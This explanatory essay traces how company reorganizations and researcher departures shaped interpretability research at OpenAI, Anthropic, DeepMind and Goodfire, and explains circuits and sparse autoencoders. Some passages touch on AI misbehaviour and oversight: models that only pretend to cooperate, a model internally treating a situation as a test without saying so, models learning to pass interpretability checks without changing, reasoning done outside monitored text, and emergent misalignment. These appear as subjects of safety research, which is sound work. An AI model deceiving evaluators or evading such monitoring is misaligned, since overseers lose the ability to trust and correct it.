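# How Corporate Reorganizations and Strategy Shifts Affect Interpretability Research at AI Companies

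## What interpretability research needs from its host

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behavior by examining its internal workings. A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image recognition, computes its output using a very large set of numbers called weights. An automatic training process, rather than an engineer, sets the weights by adjusting them over a great many examples until the outputs are good. Engineers can run the finished network and score its answers, but they cannot tell from reading billions of weights why it gave one answer and not another.

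Teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build their own AI models, do much of the best-known interpretability research. Universities and nonprofits do it too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, includes authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT, Harvard and the nonprofits FAR AI and EleutherAI. Each of these organizations is a host, meaning it employs the researchers and controls what they work with. When a host reorganizes, loses its leaders or changes its strategy, the researchers can lose some of the resources they depend on.

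### A neuron, a feature and a circuit

The field's basic vocabulary draws heavily on research into one image-recognition network, InceptionV1, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues analyzed at OpenAI in *Zoom In* (2020). A neuron in such a network multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total on if it is positive. The number it passes on is its activation. *Zoom In* describes a neuron in a middle layer that has a high activation for pictures of cars. The weights leading into it show that wheels at the bottom of the patch of image it covers raise its activation, as do windows at the top.

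"Car" is a feature here, meaning a pattern of internal activity that represents a concept the network uses. The wheel, window and car features, along with the weights that connect them, form a circuit, which is a set of connected features or neurons that carry out one computation. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer a trained network's computations in this way. Its claims can be tested, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changes when they edit its weights. Olah and colleagues tested their account of another family of neurons, which detect curves, by using it to set every weight by hand. The handmade version behaved much like the original.

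Language models contain circuits as well. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes one that is active when someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" triggers "Austin".

Most neurons are harder to interpret than the car detector. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, a single weight combines 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues attribute these multiple meanings to superposition, in which a network holds more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. In the layer after the car neuron, they found the car feature spread across neurons that mostly detect dogs. This works as long as cars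 and dogs seldom appear together. Superposition is geometrically possible because a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes the list of activations at one point in the model, *x*, and rebuilds it as a sum of entries from a long learned dictionary:

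*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each *d* is a direction in the space of activations, each *f* is the amount of that direction present, and *b* is a constant. The dictionary has far more entries than the model has neurons at that point. Training penalizes both errors in the rebuilt list and the use of many entries at once, so nearly every *f* is zero for any one input. Researchers then name an entry by looking at which texts activate it. Using this method, Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion or more.

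The need for the second network is now disputed. Nick Cammarata, who worked on the 2020 research, has since moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company. In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that flaws in the architecture and weak tools, not superposition, made InceptionV1's late layers look incoherent. With ordinary design improvements, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons became easy to interpret. Cammarata offers the general claim, that networks need no untangling, as a working hypothesis.

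Interpretability also has a more immediate use in white-box monitoring, which checks a model for problems by reading its internal activity as well as its outputs. Black-box monitoring relies only on the outputs and the model's written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic worries about relying on black-box monitoring because its Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one white-box tool. The method trains one copy of a model to turn activations into a text description and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from that description, rewarding accurate reconstruction. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed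 cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its answers did not mention one.

### Five inputs and who controls them

All of this work consumes the same five things. Which people can withhold them differs by host, and the table gives the usual arrangement.

| Input | Company | University | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | Executives, for the company's own models | Outside developers, who choose what to release | Outside developers, by public release or by contract |
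| Compute (processor time) | Leadership, which also needs it for training and products | Grant-makers, the campus computing center, shared public services | Donors and the director |
| Engineers | Managers, who can reassign them | The professor, within a grant | The director, within donors' money |
| Years of patience | Leadership's planning horizon | Grant periods, doctorates and tenure | Donors' willingness to renew |
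| Permission to publish | Management | Usually the researchers | The director, within the terms of any access contract |

Interpretability research first needs access to a model's internals. Tracing a circuit requires the weights and running an SAE requires the activations, but a chatbot customer sees only text. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, lists frontier models, their training data and plentiful compute among its team's advantages over outsiders. It also attributes part of the success of Lindsey's team at Anthropic to being among the first to look inside each new model.

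Outsiders can study an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, or contract with a model's owner for access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, which was to place interpretability researchers in the company to analyze model internals. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but pointed out that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. Each assessor gets the access OpenAI considers necessary for its evaluation.

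Even when a model is free to download, researchers need hardware that can run it. At the common two bytes per parameter, the 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, take up 810 gigabytes, so a group needs eleven high-end 80-gigabyte chips just to load the model. A model with 70 billion parameters fits on two. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) examined 184 interpretability papers and found that many researchers still used small, weak models although much better open ones existed. Its remedy is a shared service that keeps large models loaded and lets many groups experiment on them remotely, and *eDIF* (2025) describes a European counterpart. Such a service lowers the cost for a university group, but the group then depends on whoever funds and runs the service.

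Amodei holds that academics can study many parts of interpretability without huge computing resources. This is surely true of the car circuit and of any question researchers can answer with a small model, but it applies less to behavior that only the largest models show.

Interpretability research needs engineers, though this is easy to overlook because their work is rarely a paper's main result. *Zoom In* credits four of its six authors with building the software tools behind the research. Large models add to the need because they run split across many processors. *FlexModel* (2023) offered software to hide the splitting from researchers with no background in distributed computing, who otherwise struggled to contribute. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) warned that academic groups might lack engineers who specialize in the hardware. Companies employ plenty of them, but leadership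 decides where they work. Late in 2026, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, having already moved dozens, mostly from teams that train and run its models. That decision favored safety work, but leadership could also reverse it.

Interpretability research also needs patience, which is harder to quantify. Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018. *Zoom In*, published in March 2020, reported thousands of hours of study and said they had only scratched the surface of one vision model. Five years later, Amodei would still "bet strongly" only on a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years, and he warned that extremely powerful AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. A program on that timescale has to survive many annual budgets.

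Outsiders can use or check interpretability research only if the researchers have permission to publish it. A professor who studies an open-weight model ordinarily needs no one's permission, while a company employee needs the employer's. An outside group that a company gives access to its models is somewhere in between. Under the terms made public by Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's four assessors, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

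### What can last when a team does not

When a team loses one of these inputs, the team itself, its research agenda (the questions it is trying to answer and the methods it is committed to), its members' careers in the field, and its results can last for different lengths of time.

Suppose a company has a ten-person Model Internals team that aims to map every circuit in a language model using SAEs. A new head of research asks the team for product monitors within six months. The team keeps its staff, budget and name, but it stops mapping circuits. Someone counting interpretability teams from outside the company would see no change. The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both continued under changed agendas, and the DeepMind researchers write that they do not much care what their team is called.

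Suppose the company instead dissolves the team, as OpenAI did in 2024 with Superalignment, its group for controlling AI systems more capable than people. Three members continue mapping circuits at a university laboratory, two do the same at a rival company, and five take jobs building products. The team's research agenda now has two new hosts, but half of its researchers have left the field.

In both stories, what happens to the results depends on what the team published. If it published its method and code, along with SAEs trained on an open-weight model, people outside the company can keep using them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, released training code and finished tools for popular open models. A private catalog of features for a closed model becomes much less useful once the company retires the model or the last person who understands the catalog leaves.

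Results can also fail when everything else goes well. Anyone can still examine the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1, but the explanation that Olah and colleagues gave for it in 2020 may turn out to be wrong. Cammarata, a co-author who now works for a different employer, rejects it.

### Company reasons and scientific reasons

A research team may drop an agenda for company reasons or scientific ones. Company reasons apply if the agenda would have been dropped even with good results, for example because of a budget cut, a new manager or a product deadline. Scientific reasons apply if the researchers would have dropped it even if their funding and management had stayed the same. The difference matters to anyone who wants to protect such work, because a better host could have saved an agenda that lost its funding, while one that failed on its merits would also have failed, more slowly, at a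 university.

If researchers voiced doubts about their approach well before a reorganization, rather than only in the week it was announced, that is some evidence that the change had a scientific reason. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, had already given up hope of fully reverse-engineering models when Rob Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025, five months before the team announced its new direction. So the doubts were not made up to justify the announcement, though they could still have grown under company pressure that nobody outside saw.

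Stated reasons are more credible when other people can check them. The DeepMind team reports that it expected SAE-based classifiers to generalize better than ordinary ones to unfamiliar data, and that this mostly proved false. Anyone with an open-weight model can repeat that comparison. The team also denies that it changed direction to prove itself useful to Google. That may well be true, but the denial is weaker evidence because employees would probably make it either way.

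Some stated reasons fit neither heading neatly, because whether a result is disappointing depends on how soon it is needed. The DeepMind researchers want work that becomes useful within about ten years, and they give extra weight to the next two to five. Someone with a longer horizon could accept all their findings and continue with the old agenda. Their deadline comes from forecasts of AI progress, and companies like their employer largely set the pace of that progress.

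The best evidence comes from researchers outside the company who look at the same results. The DeepMind team names Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt as people outside the AI companies who had argued for a broadly similar approach. That helps its case, although the team picked the names. Cammarata's essay supports dropping SAEs but not the goal of fully understanding networks. Cammarata agrees that SAEs were a poor route but concludes that full understanding is closer than the field had feared. Cammarata has a stake too, since Goodfire's business is interpretability.

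## When leading researchers leave

A company can lose interpretability research because the person leading it takes another job, even if no executive wanted to stop the work. The company keeps its models, internal software and the team's unfinished projects, but it loses whatever the researcher knew that nobody wrote down, and sometimes colleagues leave with the researcher.

### What goes and what stays

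When a leading researcher leaves, a company loses some of its research judgment, such as knowing which neuron deserves a month of work or when a tidy explanation is probably wrong. Papers rarely record this, but *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata et al., 2021), from Chris Olah's group at OpenAI, gives some idea of it. The paper credits Gabriel Goh with leading the research and making the first discovery, and Olah with mentoring every member of the team and helping to frame the whole article. A mentor on such a project is probably harder to replace than an engineer.

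Researchers who leave also take methods they never wrote down. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) was the first long paper from Anthropic's interpretability team. Neel Nanda, one of the paper's three core researchers, had left the company by the time he recorded a three-hour spoken guide to it, *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. An unfinished project presumably leaves even more to explain than a finished paper.

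When leading researchers leave, the company keeps its models and most of the people who know how to run them. In a 2021 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah explained that ordinary research software stops working on very large models and that the necessary expertise may exist only among those who train them. He guessed that safety researchers who work at a company that trains large models, but separately from the training effort, are six months to a year behind it, and that academic groups are up to three years behind. Olah had just co-founded a company on this premise, so he was not neutral, but the difficulty he described is real.

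Researchers who leave therefore have to rebuild their tools. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that Anthropic built. It keeps a large model running on a server and lets a researcher attach a short piece of code to any named point inside the model. The code can record the activations there, or change them so the researcher can see how the output responds. Garcon is only about 1,000 lines long, but it depends on Anthropic's much larger system for running models, so anyone who left Anthropic would have to rewrite it for a new employer's system.

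The old employer has less to build, but it needs someone senior who still wants answers to the departed researcher's questions. OpenAI seems to have lacked such a person after 2020.

### OpenAI's first interpretability team

Olah came to OpenAI after four years at Google Brain. His team's main program was Circuits, a series of short articles in Distill, an online journal he had helped found. The series was introduced as an attempt to go through the image model InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. The model has about 10,000 neurons, which seemed few enough for a group effort, and outsiders could join through an open chat channel.

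Four articles appeared in 2020. On December 29, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving. He and "a handful" of colleagues planned a project, which became Anthropic, that would probably do more research and less product development. OpenAI did not mention Olah or interpretability in the announcement, but Wiblin, in his introduction to the interview, says Olah's leadership ended that same month.

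Olah, who led the Circuits team, took its agenda to Anthropic, but very few of its researchers went with him. The multimodal neurons paper, published in March 2021, listed Goh, Nick Cammarata, Michael Petrov and Chelsea Voss at OpenAI and Shan Carter at Observable, a data-visualization company. It gave no employer for Olah or Ludwig Schubert. Anthropic's paper of that December has 25 authors, and Olah is the only one whom Distill also names as a participant in Circuits. His new colleagues included people from other parts of OpenAI, some of whom had worked on its language model GPT-3. Carter joined Anthropic later, and co-signed a recruiting notice with Olah in its *Circuits Updates* (2024).

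The group that remained still had work to publish. ML Anthology, a bibliographic site, lists six Distill papers from 2021 with Olah as an author. Five of them belong to Circuits, so more than half of its nine articles came out after the split. But Olah's name on the papers suggests that the authors were finishing joint work rather than starting a new program.

The multimodal neurons paper, the sixth, examined CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. One neuron in CLIP responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read, and he advised Goh every week. Olah told Wiblin that the research would have been impossible without a state-of-the-art model and close contact with the people building it. After the split, CLIP and Radford remained at OpenAI, and Olah had to start again with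 models that Anthropic trained.

The last Circuits article, *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss et al., 2021), appeared on April 8, 2021. It examined why the weights in the final convolutional layer of many image models form horizontal stripes. The researchers suspected that the stripes preserve information about vertical position that a later averaging step would otherwise destroy. Training networks on images turned by 90 degrees turned the stripes too, and removing the averaging step eliminated them in two of three standard architectures.

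Petrov and colleagues acknowledged that this had little practical use and that they had no recommendation for people who design networks. They added that if interpretability helped make networks more capable, it would probably attract a wider range of researchers and become part of their work. They also listed follow-up experiments that nobody had yet run. According to Distill's page for the series, more articles were to come, but none followed.

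By the summer of 2022, most interpretability research at OpenAI had stopped. Several members of Olah's former team still worked there, mostly on other things. OpenAI then had roughly 100 researchers working on capabilities and 30 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. It still considered interpretability worth pursuing. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022) calls interpretability an area in which the company is "currently underinvested" and invites specialists to apply.

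In the terms used earlier, the program stopped for company reasons, although apparently no executive cancelled it. OpenAI seems to have left the choice of research directions largely to its researchers. That gives a program freedom while its leader is there, but nobody else has to continue it once the leader leaves. Petrov and colleagues had observed that interpretability had little to offer the people building models, so no other team had much reason to adopt it. Along with Amodei's departure, OpenAI announced a reorganization that put research, product and partnerships under one executive. This may also have played a part, but none of the first-hand accounts shows that it did.

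### From image models to transformers

At Anthropic, Olah's new team turned from image models to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds the result of its computation back in. Some layers contain attention heads, which carry information from one token's stream to another's. Others, called MLP layers, contain the neurons and process each token separately.

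Elhage and colleagues began with models far simpler than any product. Their models had no MLP layers and at most two attention layers, whereas GPT-3 has 96 layers and includes both kinds. For a model with one attention layer, they showed that the whole calculation splits into a sum:

*T* = Id ⊗ *UE* + Σₕ *A*ₕ ⊗ (*UV*ₕ*E*)

Here *E* turns a token into a vector and *U* turns a vector into a score for each possible next token. The first term uses only the current token, so it can learn, for example, that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Each other term belongs to one attention head, *h*. The pattern *A*ₕ determines which earlier tokens the head reads, and *UV*ₕ*E* determines how reading a given token changes the scores. A researcher can study each term separately, almost as if it were a lookup table. With two layers, one head can use another's output. The team found that some heads in such models,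 called "induction heads", look for an earlier appearance of the current token and raise the score of the token that followed it.

This was a different kind of work from labeling the car detector in InceptionV1, because the residual stream has no natural set of neurons to label. If its coordinates were rotated, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it were rotated to match, the model would behave exactly as before, so there is no particular reason for a single coordinate to represent a concept. The MLP layers do have neurons, but the team had much less success in understanding them and called this a major weakness. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream therefore carries the outputs of 25 MLP layers, which together have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

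The move preserved the vocabulary of features and circuits and the goal of reading a network's algorithm from its weights, but much of the technique had to be new. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the site for the team's papers, acknowledges that its work on transformers "builds heavily" on the original articles. It also copied their interactive format, because Distill had stopped publishing. The first papers appeared almost exactly a year after OpenAI's announcement. During that year Anthropic also had to assemble its computing cluster, on which it was spending tens of millions of dollars a year. When Olah spoke to Wiblin, Anthropic had 17 employees, and its researchers maintained the cluster themselves.

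The departures probably made the change of subject faster and more complete, but they may not have caused it. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in May 2020, while the Circuits team was still publishing on InceptionV1, and the work on CLIP was already a step toward models that handle language. Olah's team might well have turned to transformers even if everyone had stayed. But Anthropic was founded to study large models, and several of the people who had built them at OpenAI were now Olah's colleagues. Three of the four people the 2021 paper credits with core infrastructure had come from OpenAI.

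### From DeepMind to Goodfire

Tom McGrath joined DeepMind in 2019 and co-founded its interpretability team. Contrary Research, which belongs to a venture capital firm, dates his departure from Google to March 2024. MATS's *Thomas McGrath*, a short first-person biography, gives late 2023 as the end of his time at DeepMind. Both could be right if he stopped work some months before he formally left. In June 2024 he founded Goodfire with Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, who had built a recruiting company together.

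DeepMind's team continued after McGrath left, later under Nanda, the former Anthropic researcher. One reason may be that DeepMind did not lose a whole tier of management at the same time. OpenAI, by contrast, lost its head of interpretability, its vice president of research and the executive who oversaw its safety and policy teams to the same new company around the end of 2020. Few senior people remained at OpenAI who might have argued for a replacement.

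Goodfire announced a $7 million seed round in August 2024, and a $50 million Series A followed in April 2025. Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* notes that Anthropic joined the Series A, making its first direct investment in another company. In February 2026, investors put in another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

Goodfire's early product could not have justified the company's $1.25 billion valuation. Ember, launched in December 2024, lets customers find and adjust features inside open-weight models. In 2025, according to Contrary Research, Goodfire charged up to $1.90 per million tokens and limited each customer to 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer who ran at that limit all year would have paid about $50,000, so even a thousand such customers would have brought in only about $50 million. Investors were presumably counting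 on a much bigger business.

McGrath described one on the day Goodfire announced the round. His Goodfire essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, proposes using interpretability to control what a model learns from each piece of training data. Suppose a model trains on text in which it solves arithmetic problems while talking like a pirate. It gets better at arithmetic but also picks up the pirate talk. To separate the two, Goodfire takes the gradient, which is the direction training pushes the model, and measures how far it points along each feature of a sparse autoencoder. It weights each measurement by how active the feature is and averages over the text. Someone could then let the model learn the arithmetic without the pirate talk.

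Deleting the pirate part of the gradient fails because the model finds another way to learn the same thing. McGrath reports that other algorithms work, though so far mostly for fairly simple behaviors. He also wants to learn new science from models trained on biological and other data. Goodfire has worked with the Arc Institute, a nonprofit, on a model of DNA.

The approach appeals to McGrath largely because it makes success measurable. Researchers can check whether their tools made training produce the result they wanted, and improve the tools until they do. That is a sensible way to run a research program, and AI developers might buy tools that work this way. The investors probably chose a company whose agenda already suited them, rather than imposing one. Before the first funding round, McGrath had left Google intending to make interpretability useful, and Ho had argued publicly, in December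 2023, that for-profit safety organizations could grow faster than nonprofits.

Their expectations could matter more when a safety question conflicts with a sale. Amodei has proposed using interpretability as an independent test of finished models. If developers also use it in training, a model might learn to pass the test without changing its underlying behavior. McGrath takes this objection seriously and suggests training with one set of techniques and testing with another. He also describes an experiment on hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. Goodfire used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to reward the model for hallucinating less. The probe read a frozen copy of the model, which training could not alter. After billions of tokens of training, the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model as well.

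That result is encouraging, but it covers only one behavior and one kind of probe. A company that has to justify a $1.25 billion valuation also has a strong reason to consider the problem solved, so it would be better if researchers with no financial stake repeated the experiment on other behaviors.

### Whether departures spread the field

These careers support the view that departures spread interpretability research rather than destroy it. Olah's move produced Anthropic's team, and McGrath's led to Goodfire. Nanda went from Anthropic to DeepMind. Goodfire also hired Cammarata, who had stayed at OpenAI in 2020. Jacob Hilton worked on interpretability at OpenAI and now, according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*, directs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of interpretability. The ideas have also spread beyond these researchers. Course notes from the Bau Lab, a university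 research group, trace Anthropic's papers back to the Distill series.

Through this spread, DeepMind and Anthropic each lost a valued researcher but kept their interpretability programs. OpenAI lost its program, at least for a while. From April 2021, when the last Circuits article appeared, to August 2022, when OpenAI described itself as underinvested in interpretability, it owned GPT-3 but did little to examine the inside of its models. For much of 2021, the researchers keenest to do that work were at Anthropic, which was still building its tools, and were studying transformers with two layers or fewer. OpenAI later formed a new interpretability group, then went through another round of departures in 2024.

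The work on InceptionV1 also stopped well short of its goal of going through every layer. The Circuits overview of the model's neurons covers only the first five. Cammarata returned to the late layers in 2026, while at Goodfire. Five years is a long delay, although someone who thinks language models matter far more than image models could reasonably say the researchers were right to leave the work unfinished.

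Both big moves also depended on funding. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who cares about AI safety, led Anthropic's first funding round, and venture capital firms backed Goodfire within months of its founding. Researchers who leave when investors aren't interested in their subject may be unable to fund a new team.

These examples are also a poor sample. Olah and McGrath are easy to study because the companies they co-founded succeeded and publish a great deal. A researcher who failed to raise money, or who left interpretability for a product job, would have given no interviews about it and would appear in no funding announcement. A fairer test would follow everyone on a team. Of the nine participants Distill lists for Circuits, three (Olah, Carter and Cammarata) later did interpretability research at a new company. There is less public information about the other six, and some of them may have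 continued the work at OpenAI or elsewhere.

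## When the parent team is dissolved: Superalignment at OpenAI

By 2023 OpenAI was doing interpretability research again, within a much larger team called Superalignment. The company dissolved that team in May 2024, after ten months. The interpretability researchers lost both of the team's leaders and several colleagues, but their work continued, unlike that of the Circuits program three years earlier.

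### A check on an automated researcher

In July 2023, OpenAI formed the Superalignment team to learn within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company put Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, in charge and promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Most of the first members came from OpenAI's existing alignment team or other research groups in the company.

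The Superalignment team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it at enormous scale to work on aligning superintelligence. OpenAI first had to find out whether it could trust this automated researcher. The team meant to search automatically for bad behavior and to use interpretability to search for "problematic internals". It would then train some models to be misaligned on purpose and see whether its methods caught them.

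Leike explained the reasoning three weeks later to the podcast host Daniel Filan (2023), in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*. A model that only pretends to cooperate can give the same answers as one that does cooperate. The team therefore wanted tests that a model had never been rewarded for passing during training, since it could not have learned to fake those. Searching inside a model for evidence that it was plotting against its developers would be one such test.

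Leike did not think the plan depended on interpretability, which he called "neither necessary, nor sufficient." He thought researchers might solve alignment by studying behavior alone, and that even a full understanding of a model's internals would not tell them how to align a superintelligent one. But he thought it would be crazy not to try interpretability, since researchers can measure every activation in a network exactly and change any of them at will. He did not believe the field had yet had a clear success with language models. He said he would be impressed if someone examined a reward model (the model that scores answers during training) as large as GPT-4 and learned something new about it.

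Leike also hoped to automate interpretability. A person can study one neuron closely, but nobody can do that for every neuron in a large model, so he wanted AI to do it. Earlier in 2023, OpenAI researchers had used GPT-4 to write explanations of individual neurons in a smaller language model, including one that responded to text about Canada. Ten people wrote the paper on this work, including Leo Gao, Jeffrey Wu, Dan Mossing, and two researchers from the old Circuits team, Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh.

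Interpretability therefore had a specific role in the plan, but its leader believed the plan might succeed without it. A research program in that position is vulnerable if the company later has to make cuts.

### The resignations of May 2024

Superalignment may have lost Ilya Sutskever, one of its two leaders, well before it ended. OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but Altman was back as chief executive within days. Goldman and Kahn (2024) report in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Sutskever seemed to disappear after Altman's return, and that many people wondered whether the company had forced him out.

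Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence. Leike wrote on May 17 that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, that they had reached a "breaking point", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also complained that the company had put too little computing power into research on controlling systems smarter than people.

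OpenAI described the team's dissolution as a reorganization, telling Axios that it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research and had begun doing so "weeks ago" (*OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, added in a post signed by him and Altman that the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns.

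Both accounts can be true. If OpenAI had started moving people weeks earlier, the resignations cannot fully explain the dissolution, and the reorganization may have been one of the things Leike objected to. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment for company reasons. There is no sign of a scientific reason, and neither side suggested that the team's research had gone badly.

People have long disagreed about whether integration helps or harms such work. Google and Meta had also spread their safety and responsibility staff across the company, and like OpenAI they argued that this work should not be isolated. Critics told Axios that a dedicated team is better at getting resources and a say in decisions. Interpretability is a useful case for judging this because its researchers publish under their own names, so readers can see what they did next.

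### The GPT-4 autoencoder

On June 6, 2024, three weeks after the team ended, OpenAI released *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024), whose authors still called themselves the "Superalignment Interpretability team". They thank Sutskever and Leike for creating the conditions for the work, and David Farhi, another OpenAI researcher, for supporting it after the two left.

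The paper is about how to make sparse autoencoders very large. For a list of activations, *x*, and an amount *f* of each dictionary entry, the standard training method tries to make this quantity small:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + … + |*f*ₘ|)

Here *x̂* is the rebuilt list, so the first part measures the error. The second part penalizes using many entries, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Training can also reduce the penalty by making every *f* a little too small, which weakens the rebuilt activations. Researchers cannot directly choose how many entries will be active, so they have to try different values of *λ*.

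Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a fixed rule, which Goh had suggested and two other researchers had first described in 2013. The autoencoder calculates all the *f*s for a token, keeps the *k* largest and sets the others to zero. If *k* is 32, at most 32 entries describe each token. Training then only has to reduce the error. This gave more accurate reconstructions for the same number of active entries, and the advantage grew as the autoencoders got larger.

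In large dictionaries, many entries stop activating during training and never recover, which makes them "dead". In Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million entries, only 12 million were still alive at the end. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of entries die when they did nothing to prevent it. To reduce this, they initialized the encoder, which reads activations, to match the decoder, which rebuilds them, and they trained dead entries to predict the remaining error. In their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million entries, only 7% were dead.

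They trained that one on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens, taken five-sixths of the way through the model. Some of the resulting features are easy to recognize, such as one that is active on phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. Others make little sense. In *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, Simon Willison (2024) describes trying OpenAI's public viewer on the day of release and finding a feature that seemed to mix divine approval with patients discussing their medicines and reports reaching the Admiralty. The viewer included 65,536 features, about 0.4% of the total.

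OpenAI was frank about how much the autoencoder missed. One test replaces GPT-4's real activations with the rebuilt ones and checks how well the model still predicts text. The autoencoder scored 98.2% on a measure that other researchers had used. But that measure compares it with deleting the activations, which does so much damage that even a poor autoencoder scores well. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much computation it would take to train an ordinary model to predict text equally well, which was about 10% of what went into GPT-4.

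OpenAI listed other limits in its announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024). Many features had no clear meaning, and researchers had no good way to check the meanings they assigned. A complete map of a leading model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features. An autoencoder is also applied at a single point in the model, so it cannot show how the model computes a feature or what later layers do with it. OpenAI planned to test whether the features could help monitor and steer its leading models.

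In *오픈AI, 챗GPT ‘환각’ 이유 밝힌다…역설계로 오작동 원인 추적*, published that week by the South Korean newspaper 매일경제, David Bau of Northeastern University called the research exciting progress, mainly because it made the autoencoder more efficient, but thought the technique needed refining before people could rely on it. The newspaper also mentioned a suspicion that OpenAI had released the work to show that it took AI risks seriously. The timing may well have suited the company, but the research was good enough for Gao and colleagues to present it in a talk at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025.

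### Who left and who stayed

Two of the nine authors, Sutskever and Leike, had left OpenAI before the paper came out. Leike joined Anthropic in May, and Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June.

Wu left within three months of publication. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, named him as one of eight more safety researchers who had left after the two leaders, but did not say where he went. His departure probably mattered more to the project than Sutskever's, because Wu had managed its core researchers and built the viewer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI until April, told Goldman that the number of people working on AGI safety there had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He thought people were giving up one by one rather than leaving together. He also said that some of those who remained had moved to teams where they could do similar work. Kokotajlo was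 a critic of the company, and his count covers much more than interpretability, but OpenAI did not offer a different number in the reply that Goldman quotes.

Gao, the paper's main contributor, and Tom Dupré la Tour, who had refined its scaling laws, both published interpretability research from OpenAI in 2025. Goh, Alec Radford and Rajan Troll had given advice rather than run experiments. The acknowledgements in Gao's next major paper include all three, and Wu, for discussions, but don't list where they worked by then. Henk Tillman, who had worked on automatic explanations of the features, is not an author of that later paper.

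Losses were heavier for the 2023 paper on explaining neurons. At least five of its ten authors had left OpenAI by the end of August 2024: Sutskever, Leike, Wu, Steven Bills and William Saunders. Cammarata later went to Goodfire. Gao and Mossing stayed at OpenAI, and Mossing came to lead its interpretability team.

### Persona features

The first well-known result from the new arrangement came in June 2025 and concerned emergent misalignment. Training a finished model further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on subjects that have nothing to do with code.

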